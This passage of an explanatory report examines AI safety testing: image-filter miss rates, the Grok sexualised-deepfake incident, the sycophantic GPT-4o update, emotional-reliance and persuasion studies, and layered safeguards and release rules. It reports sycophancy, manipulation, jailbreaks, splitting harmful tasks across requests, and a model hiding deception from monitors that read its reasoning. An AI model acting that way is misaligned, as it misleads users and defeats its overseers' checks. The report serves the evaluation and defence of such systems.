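The filters missed 1.6% of the sexual videos that used someone's likeness and about 4% of those that didn't. It makes sense to be stricter about likenesses because those videos have an identifiable victim. The self-harm filter missed very little, but blocked more harmless videos than any other filter. The filters scan frames, captions and transcripts of the sound. A transcript would include a spoken threat but wouldn't identify the voice as a particular politician's.

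OpenAI reports the ChatGPT Images 2.5 results as a share of all adversarial prompts, including those that led to a safe picture, which makes them look better than Sora's. With one of the two new models, unsafe images reached the user for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. But 77.0% of prompts led to a safe picture, so the filters had nothing to stop, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the roughly 23% that called for blocking, which is close to several of Sora's results. The two products were tested on different prompts, so these figures don't show which is safer.

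Small test sets are another problem. For sexual content, the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. All the percentages in that category fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean four unsafe images from the old model and one from the new. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI notes that none of the changes in unsafe images was statistically significant.

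OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary users would see such images. But people who want forbidden images will send difficult prompts, and they can send many of them. At a rate of 1.09%, a million such prompts would yield about 10,900 images that break the rules.

### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images on a large scale in early 2026. A new feature let people upload photographs of strangers and celebrities, edit them to show the people in underwear or bikinis, and post the results on X, Musk's social network. The feature launched on December 29, 2025, and use peaked at 199,612 requests on January 2, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

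The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted publicly over 11 days (MLex, 2026, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*).

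The sample was large enough to establish the scale. The figure for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other images, about 20 of the 100 would be errors. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH also didn't assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Even if people had agreed in nine out of ten cases, 300,000 images would have been made without consent.

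Musk said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes produce something unexpected, which the company then fixes (Taylor Wessing, *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases*, 2026). The hacking explanation doesn't fit the evidence well, because about 65% of the sampled images were sexualised, and users rarely need to hack a product to get its usual output. The problem more likely arose because xAI released a tool for editing photographs of real people without an effective check on consent or on the result. A tester could have found it with a photograph of a clothed volunteer and a plainly worded request.

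The fix was also incomplete. X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, then announced on January 14 that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The change reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok assistant on X. On the morning of January 15, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. Testers therefore need to repeat a failed test everywhere users can reach the model.

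Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok before the investigation opened, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (2026), from the anonymous news site Intelligibberish, says California issued its order to stop on January 16 and the European Commission opened its inquiry on January 26. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok. A Commission official said X had lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into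 X over sexually explicit images*.

The EU also changed its AI Act, which since December 2, 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual or intimate content. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

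Providers can still offer image systems that include robust technical safeguards, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Testing therefore matters legally as well as technically. For example, a developer whose filters miss one difficult prompt in 200 will want to know whether that counts as robust. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

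Sexual images don't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so its capability thresholds wouldn't block the release of a model that makes them. Developers need a separate rule for delaying a release when a model does badly on this kind of test.

### Choosing what to test

Users made the Grok images by submitting a photograph and a request, and the model returned an altered photograph. A test matrix lists every combination of input, output and harm, which can help testers find harmful combinations before users do.

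A hypothetical assistant accepts text, images and sound and can produce all three. Users can combine inputs, so there are seven possibilities: three single inputs, three pairs, and all three together. With three outputs and five harms, the matrix has 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 cells. A tester who listed only single inputs would have 45 cells and would miss combinations such as a photograph with typed instructions. Adding video as an input and an output would raise the total to 15 × 4 × 5 = 300.

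Some risks can't arise with some types of input and output. For example, a model can't imitate a voice unless it can produce sound, and it can't recognise a stranger unless it is given an image, video or recording of them.

| Harm | Possible cells | Test first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 7 × 3 = 21 | Photograph and text to text | A beginner can show a problem without having to describe it |
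| Voice imitation | 7 × 1 = 7 | Recording and text to sound | The user can supply the voice to copy |
| Identifying a private person | 6 × 3 = 18 | Photograph and text to text | Anyone can photograph a stranger |
| Sexual images of a real person | 7 × 1 = 7 | Photograph and text to image | Grok's users caused harm this way |
| Fraud | 7 × 3 = 21 | Text to sound | A convincing voice could be used in scam calls |

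That leaves 74 cells. Testing each with 200 prompts would take 14,800 prompts in total. If a specialist needed five minutes to judge each result, judging them all would take more than 1,200 hours.

The tester can save most of that time by concentrating on cells where the input contains something the user couldn't easily type, or where existing filters don't examine the material. If separate software transcribes speech before it reaches the model, a small sample of spoken requests may be enough.

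One reasonable plan would give 200 prompts to each of the five cells in the table and 20 to each of the other 69. That makes 2,380 prompts, or about 200 hours of marking. Twenty prompts will usually expose a large gap but not a small one. If a route works for 10% of harmful requests, 20 prompts have an 88% chance of revealing it, but if it works for 1%, the chance is only 18%. A clean result in these cells means the tester found no obvious problem, and any failure is a reason to test that cell more thoroughly.

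### Provenance marks and consent

Developers also add provenance marks to show which tool made an image or video. ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses C2PA metadata, which is a record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind in the picture itself. Sora 2 used C2PA metadata and put a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos.

A screenshot doesn't keep an image's metadata, but an invisible watermark may survive because it is part of the picture. OpenAI says it added SynthID, an invisible watermark, to make provenance more resilient. Its system cards for Sora 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 report no tests of how often the watermarks survive, so outsiders can't tell from the cards how much SynthID helps.

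Developers could fairly easily measure how often metadata and watermarks survive ordinary use. They could add both to 1,000 generated images, then crop, compress, screenshot and upload the images to popular apps, and count how many marks a detector still finds. They should also run the detector on 1,000 real photographs to check for false alarms. Suppose 40% of the generated images keep their metadata and 90% keep their watermark. If the two marks fail independently, 94% of the images keep at least one. If every image that loses its watermark also loses its metadata, the figure is 90%.

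A durable mark can confirm that an image came from a particular tool, but a missing mark doesn't prove that a photograph is real, because some tools don't add one. The Brussels Times' *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays* (2026) reports that the EU's new deadline for transparency measures on AI-generated content was also December 2, 2026. But a label does little for a student whose classmates know that a nude picture of her is fake and share it anyway. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said neither transparency nor removing the images afterwards was enough.

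Consent rules are meant to prevent such images from being made. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo, which also let them control how others used their likeness. OpenAI later relaxed this rule. Its *Creating with Sora safely* says users can upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them have consented.

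The second rule provides much weaker evidence of consent, because the uploader confirms it on everyone else's behalf. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner can lie. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and always watermarked them, but the filters have to work even when the claim of consent is false, so testers should measure how they perform in that case.

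## Testing models that remember and adapt to their users

Most safety tests begin with an empty conversation. This makes results easy to compare, but it leaves out whatever a personalised model has learned about its user. A chatbot might tell a stranger that a business plan will lose money, but praise the same plan to a user who has spent months explaining how much they need it to work.

### How personalisation can cause harm

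| Kind of personalisation | What changes | A possible route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Facts and past conversations carry over into new ones | The model repeats what the user liked hearing before, or mentions a private fact in the wrong setting |
| Connected accounts | The model can read the user's email, calendar or files | It reveals facts about the user, or about other people who never agreed to share them |
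| Chosen personality | The user or developer sets the model's manner | A warm, attentive manner encourages the user to depend on it |
| Training on user approval | The developer rewards answers that users rate highly | The model learns to please people even when they are wrong |

Training on approval adapts a model to its users as a group, so it also affects people who have never switched memory on. It can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Memory may make the flattery more convincing, because the model can draw on details about what a particular person is proud of. The same details could help it choose the argument most likely to change that person's mind.

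A model can cause trouble by repeating private facts, even when it gets them right. A woman might tell her assistant in January that she is pregnant, then ask it in March to write to her manager about changing shifts. A draft that mentioned the pregnancy would still pass a test of accuracy.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards can fall short. Longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it handles each risky message properly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over 100 such messages. One mistake may also make others more likely, because the bad reply stays in the conversation and the model may imitate it. If the model has memory, the bad reply may carry over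 into later conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The problem came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more like the ones that scored well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

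An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

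OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- **Automated tests** of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A model that agrees too readily with an ordinary user could pass them.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new model.
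- **Expert testers** worried about its tone, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy.

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The trial also measured patterns of use, which may look the same for a satisfied user and for one who is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

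OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of bad behaviour could reach many people.

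Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the concerns are based on testers' impressions and user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an extra trial stage with volunteers, and said it would announce small updates too. These changes address the actual failure quite well, but whether they work depends on someone being willing to delay a popular model because a few experienced testers dislike it.

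OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Testing the model with memory on and off before release could have helped determine whether the effect was widespread.

### Studies of emotional reliance

Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies of how people engage emotionally with ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also received 4,076 survey responses.

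Emotional use was very uneven among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide this, because if one user in 100 shows signs of dependence in half their conversations and the other 99 show none, the average is only 0.5%.

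The second study was a randomised trial, because observing users can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely or lonely people use it more. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, practical or no set topic), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

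Phang and colleagues reported that voice users did better than text users on several of these measures, after adjusting for how long people used the model. This adjustment could bias the comparison, because participants chose how long to use the model after the researchers had assigned them to a group. If an engaging voice kept lonely people talking for longer, voice and text users who spent the same amount of time would be different kinds of people.

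In their more cautious revised account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues reported no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use is therefore a useful warning sign, but the trial doesn't show that it causes the harm.

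The trial also had no group without a chatbot. By the end, participants were less lonely on average and spent less time with other people, but both changes might have happened anyway. In another study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days less lonely than the control group. But loneliness fell in the control group too, which the researchers put down to the study's repeated measurements. Without that group, the chatbot would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement.

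*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better designed for this purpose. The researchers randomly assigned people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to do something without AI, and checked every day that they did so. They also examined whether people who wanted more social contact would see the chatbot as more human, and whether this perception would change the chatbot's effects on their relationships.

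None of these results isolates the effect of memory. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the researchers left memory on for both text and voice users, so they had no group without memory for comparison.

### From percentages to people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often signs of distress appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for users active in a given week:

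| Sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. OpenAI did not give a user total with these figures. If it had the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. If it had 800 million, 0.15% would be 1.2 million. Even if the model responded badly to only one in 100 of the smaller group, that would be 7,500 people a week. The number affected over a year could be much larger, depending on how many of the same people are affected each week.

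Small errors in detection can greatly change these estimates. Among a million users, a true rate of 0.15% is 1,500 people. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would flag about 2,350 people, a reported rate of 0.235%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

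OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, on a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 50.7% for the August 15 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October 3 version. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by about 80% in real use. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

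The clinicians' figure uses a different starting point from the other two, so it doesn't contradict them. It may be the most informative of the three, because OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models good behaviour and to track it, so a model might do well by learning what the guides reward. Clinicians can notice when a reply follows the guide but would still be unhelpful to a real patient. However, they reached the same verdict as one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97.6% shouldn't be taken as near-perfect care.

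All of these figures describe the model's replies. A chatbot can tell someone in every conversation to see their friends and still be the reason they stay at home. To detect such effects, researchers have to study what users do outside their conversations with the model.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests for future releases. It has also tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time. That work so far covers self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse, but it doesn't measure how well they help the model recognise risk.

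### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Studies seem to conflict on how much more persuasive a model becomes when it has personal details about the person it is talking to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a large gain in debates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a very small one.

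Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. To personalise the replies, they gave the model the person's opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included such details, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

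| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Several differences could explain the conflict. Salvi and colleagues compared AI with ordinary people. If a personalised AI outperforms a person, part of the gain may come from the AI's general skill. Measuring what the personal details add requires a comparison with the same AI without them. The same result can also sound much smaller in different units. If someone starts at even odds of agreeing, raising those odds by 50% increases their chance of agreeing by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

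Small trials can also miss small effects. If people's answers typically varied by about 20 points for unrelated reasons, a trial with 450 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more. Detecting an effect of 0.43 points would take about 34,000 people in each group. Small trials that do find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

The larger experiments are better evidence about political conversations between strangers and a chatbot, where personal details don't appear to add much. They are weaker evidence about a companion chatbot that someone has used for a year, because the researchers supplied only an opinion, a short explanation and some facts such as age and party. That is very different from having a record that a user is frightened of losing their children. An average can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

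The later study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to compare the best models with skilled human persuaders. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

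The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were very poor at noticing false claims.

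None of the main experiments gave the AI personal data, so they don't settle the dispute about personalisation. They do show that an AI can be very persuasive without private information, so a developer that removed all personal data from its model would still face most of the persuasion risk.

Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. These results are reassuring about a single conversation, but they may not apply to personal assistants, which people use repeatedly.

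The effects of repeated conversations might accumulate. If each conversation moved someone by 2 points and the effect halved every month, one conversation a month would build up to about 4 points, and one a week to about 13. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which probably overstates the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies of this question.

### Monitoring instead of testing

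OpenAI would rather monitor for manipulation after release than test for it beforehand, whereas Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that this threshold builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that the company will keep working to measure the risk.

The 2026 persuasion study offers some support for OpenAI's position. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. Their participants also gave a median of 14 minutes of attention, which strangers rarely give to a political message. Unlike a laboratory test, monitoring can reveal a network of accounts sending similar messages.

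But a private conversation between a user and a chatbot they trust involves no network of accounts to find. The user may not complain, because successful manipulation feels like changing your mind, and participants in the study could hardly tell when the AI was giving them false claims. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because the flattery was obvious, but a model that slowly made people more suspicious of their families would be harder to spot.

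Monitoring also needs a comparison group. If 3% of users change their view on vaccines in a month, a developer can't tell how many would have done so without the chatbot. Experiments can measure the chatbot's effect directly, and these studies show that such experiments are feasible. OpenAI already tests for emotional reliance before release, even though that harm also develops over time. It could test for manipulation before release too, and use monitoring to catch what the tests miss.

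### A test that lasts for months

A tester can begin without any real users. One language model plays a person with a history, such as a retired teacher who has recently lost his wife, and talks to the model under test over many sessions. A sound test would include at least these steps:

1. Write a varied set of simulated users, including some who are lonely, young, delusional or in debt, and some who are doing well.
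2. Run each through the same series of sessions, with gaps that represent days or weeks.
3. Repeat the series with memory off, and again with memory on but filled with another person's uneventful history.
4. Ask the same important questions at the start, middle and end.
5. Have specialists judge a sample of the replies without knowing which version they came from.

The unrelated history in step 3 helps to show why a model gets worse. If any history has this effect, the cause may be the amount of text the model has to process, but if only the user's own history does, the personal content is probably responsible.

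Sycophancy is fairly easy to measure this way. The tester can ask whether a business plan is sound, both as a neutral user and as one whose stored history shows that he has already left his job to pursue it. If the model points out the plan's main flaw in 90% of the neutral cases and 60% of the others, the history has made it 30 percentage points less likely to mention the flaw. The model should be gentler with the user who has left his job, but it should still tell him about the flaw.

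To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of serious failures from 4% to 8%, a tester would need about 550 independent user histories in each group. Twenty sessions with the same simulated user don't count as 20 independent histories, because a failure in one session may carry over into the next.

Privacy needs a separate test. The tester can plant a private fact in an early session and later set three kinds of task: one that needs the fact, one that has nothing to do with it, and one whose result other people will see. For example, the model should take a user's nut allergy into account when planning dinner, but leave a miscarriage out of a birthday speech. The test needs to score both appropriate use and leaks, because a model that never used its memory would get a perfect score if only leaks counted.

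A low leak rate can still be too high. If the model reveals something private in 2% of the messages it writes to other people, a user who sends one such message a week has about a 65% chance of at least one leak in a year. Testers should also delete a fact and check whether it reappears in later sessions, since it may survive in a summary or a connected email account. The account may also hold other people's private information, so the test should cover that too.

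Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot behaves but not how it affects people, because a language model playing a lonely man doesn't become lonelier.

### Trials and staged release

A trial with people can fill part of this gap. It would randomly assign participants to a chatbot with memory, a chatbot without memory or no chatbot, and continue for months. Researchers should decide in advance what result would make them stop the trial. If they include people with a history of depression or psychosis, clinicians need to monitor those participants throughout. Excluding them would make the trial safer but increase the risk to people who use the product later.

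The next step is a staged release, in which the developer gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group and compares them with everyone else. The groups must be large enough to reveal small changes in rare problems. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of unhealthy attachment and a new feature raises this by a fifth, to 0.18%. With 10,000 people in each group, the developer would expect 15 cases among those using the old version and 18 among those using the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the developer would need about 290,000 people in each group.

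A study of about 500,000 people would include only 0.1% of the users of a service with 500 million, so a large developer could measure rare harms that no university could. The GPT-4o release showed why the measurements have to include more than approval and time spent. Short surveys about sleep, friends and work would be a start.

Consent makes this harder. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to take part. This seems right, but volunteers may be less vulnerable than the people the developer most needs to learn about. A developer can reduce the problem by deliberately recruiting vulnerable volunteers and by running the earlier tests on a feature before anyone tries it.

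### Voice companions and children

Real-time voice might deepen attachment, since a voice can sound patient or pleased to hear from someone. In an early sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their emotional classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, the model's own messages showed emotional signs more often in text than in either voice. The results may differ because people who choose voice want a different kind of conversation.

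This is weak evidence about voice companions because nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and most did little more than the required five minutes a day. Their experience was very different from that of someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night. Voice may, however, weaken persuasion that relies on presenting a lot of information quickly. An AI speaking at 150 words a minute would need about two minutes to say the 294 words it could type at once, and a human could speak just as fast.

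Developers know even less about children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults, and the largest age group in the OpenAI and MIT trial was 31 to 40. Results from adults may be a poor guide to how a chatbot's constant attention affects a 13-year-old who has had few close friendships to compare it with.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and to send some conversations that show acute distress to a model that follows safety rules more consistently. These measures depend on recognising a user's age or distress. An age check that correctly identifies 95% of under-18s would still treat 5,000 of every 100,000 under-18s as adults.

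Memory could help a model recognise and protect teenagers. A user who mentions her fourteenth birthday in March should still get a teenager's protections in June, even if she then claims to be 20. Testers can check this with simulated teenagers, without putting real ones at risk. They should include cases where the only clue to the user's age is a school timetable in a connected calendar, and cases where an adult is talking about his daughter's homework. Trials with real teenagers need parental consent and independent ethical review, and it would be hard to justify giving any of them a version of the model that the developer suspects is worse.

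## Testing safeguards and deciding whether to release

Once a model has reached a capability threshold, or its developer can't rule out that it has, the developer has to test the model's safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it.

### The layers of protection

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes between a malicious user getting harmful help from a model and a model causing harm by acting on its own. For each danger, OpenAI identifies the plausible routes to severe harm and picks safeguards to block them. It also decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform.

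| Layer | How it lowers risk | How developers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | People and automated attackers try to get harmful answers, and testers record how much effort each success took |
| Classifiers | Separate programs check requests and answers, and block or report suspicious ones | Testers measure how much misuse the classifiers catch and how much harmless use they stop |
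| Account checks | The developer verifies customers' identities and bans abusers | Testers try to open many accounts unnoticed, or to come back after a ban |
| Tiered access | Only approved customers get the most dangerous abilities | The developer widens access in steps and looks for abuse at each one |
| Weight security | Thieves can't copy the model and strip out its safeguards | Specialists try to break in |
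| Containment and monitoring | The model has limited access to tools and networks, and another program can stop it | Testers play the part of a rogue model, or train one, and see whether the monitors notice |

OpenAI used to test safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It dropped this method in 2025, calling it flawed. A low score may only mean that the model refused some plainly worded questions, which a determined attacker would reword.

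A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, described in *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Another OpenAI test accounts for repeated attempts. An automated attacker adjusts its approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts.

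Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI has therefore worked on safeguards that consider several conversations together, and it monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. These safeguards matter even more for a model with memory, because a user could spread the requests over several months and rely on the model to put the pieces together.

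Weight security protects all the other layers, since a thief with the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model without classifiers or account checks. Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level (CCL), based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level "2+", which can include background checks and simulated attacks by well-funded intruders. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level 4.

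Google accepts the lower security level for weapons risks partly because the people who would gain most from the model's help probably couldn't steal it. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a more skilled thief could sell the weights to those people or publish them.

OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from the isolated systems where it trains models. It began relying less on isolation alone after the Hugging Face breach.

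### When layers fail together

Several imperfect layers can provide very strong protection, but only if they fail on different attempts. Suppose a developer has three layers and each misses 10% of misuse attempts. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three layers fail on the same attempts, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. The actual share will usually be somewhere in between. For example, 5% of attempts might use a trick that defeats every layer, while each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so each still misses 10% overall.

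| How the failures overlap | Attempts that get past all three layers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10 |
| One trick defeats every layer | About 500 |
| All on the same attempts | 1,000 |

A developer that tested each layer separately would get the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, it has to run the same attempts through the whole system and count how many get past every layer.

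Safeguards are more likely to fail together if they use the same information. A request disguised as a student's homework might get past both the model and a classifier, because both rely on the same words. An identity check uses different evidence, so the disguise wouldn't help.

The same problem affects safeguards against a misaligned model. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning. A model that learned to deceive people might also learn to keep the deception out of that reasoning, and then its alignment training and the monitor would fail together.

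### Three decision rules

| Developer | What it prepares | When it can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A residual risk assessment, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL | The remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| OpenAI | A Safeguards Report covering the routes to harm, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any limits of the evidence | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
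| Anthropic | A Risk Report covering the model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards | The benefits justify the remaining risk |

When Google assesses residual risk, it can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A private trial with 50 companies may therefore need less protection than a public launch. A safety case adds an explicit argument to these estimates. For a model that could help with biological weapons, it might argue that amateurs can't get past the refusals, that monitoring would catch any who did, and that nobody can steal the weights. If one of these claims is false, reviewers can see which part of the argument fails.

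OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can also act without the group, so the group that knows most about the evidence can't block a release by itself. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

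Anthropic's rule differs in that it explicitly considers benefits. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000 people, or 5 expected deaths a year. If the model would also save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research, a rule that weighs risk against benefit would favour release, while a rule that limits the chance of such an attack to 1 in 10,000 a year would forbid it.

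The argument for weighing benefits is that people also die when a useful model is withheld. But the estimate of 50 comes from the company that wants to sell the model, and the people who might die in an attack haven't agreed to take that risk. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. If a competitor's safer model would do the same research six months later, releasing this one only brings the research forward by six months.

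Google and OpenAI also have to make this kind of judgement, because neither gives a number for acceptable risk. Google says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so benefits can also influence its decisions.

### What competitors have released

OpenAI and Google can both take competitors' models into account. This is called marginal-risk reasoning because it concerns how much risk one more model adds.

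If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other company did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support that claim.

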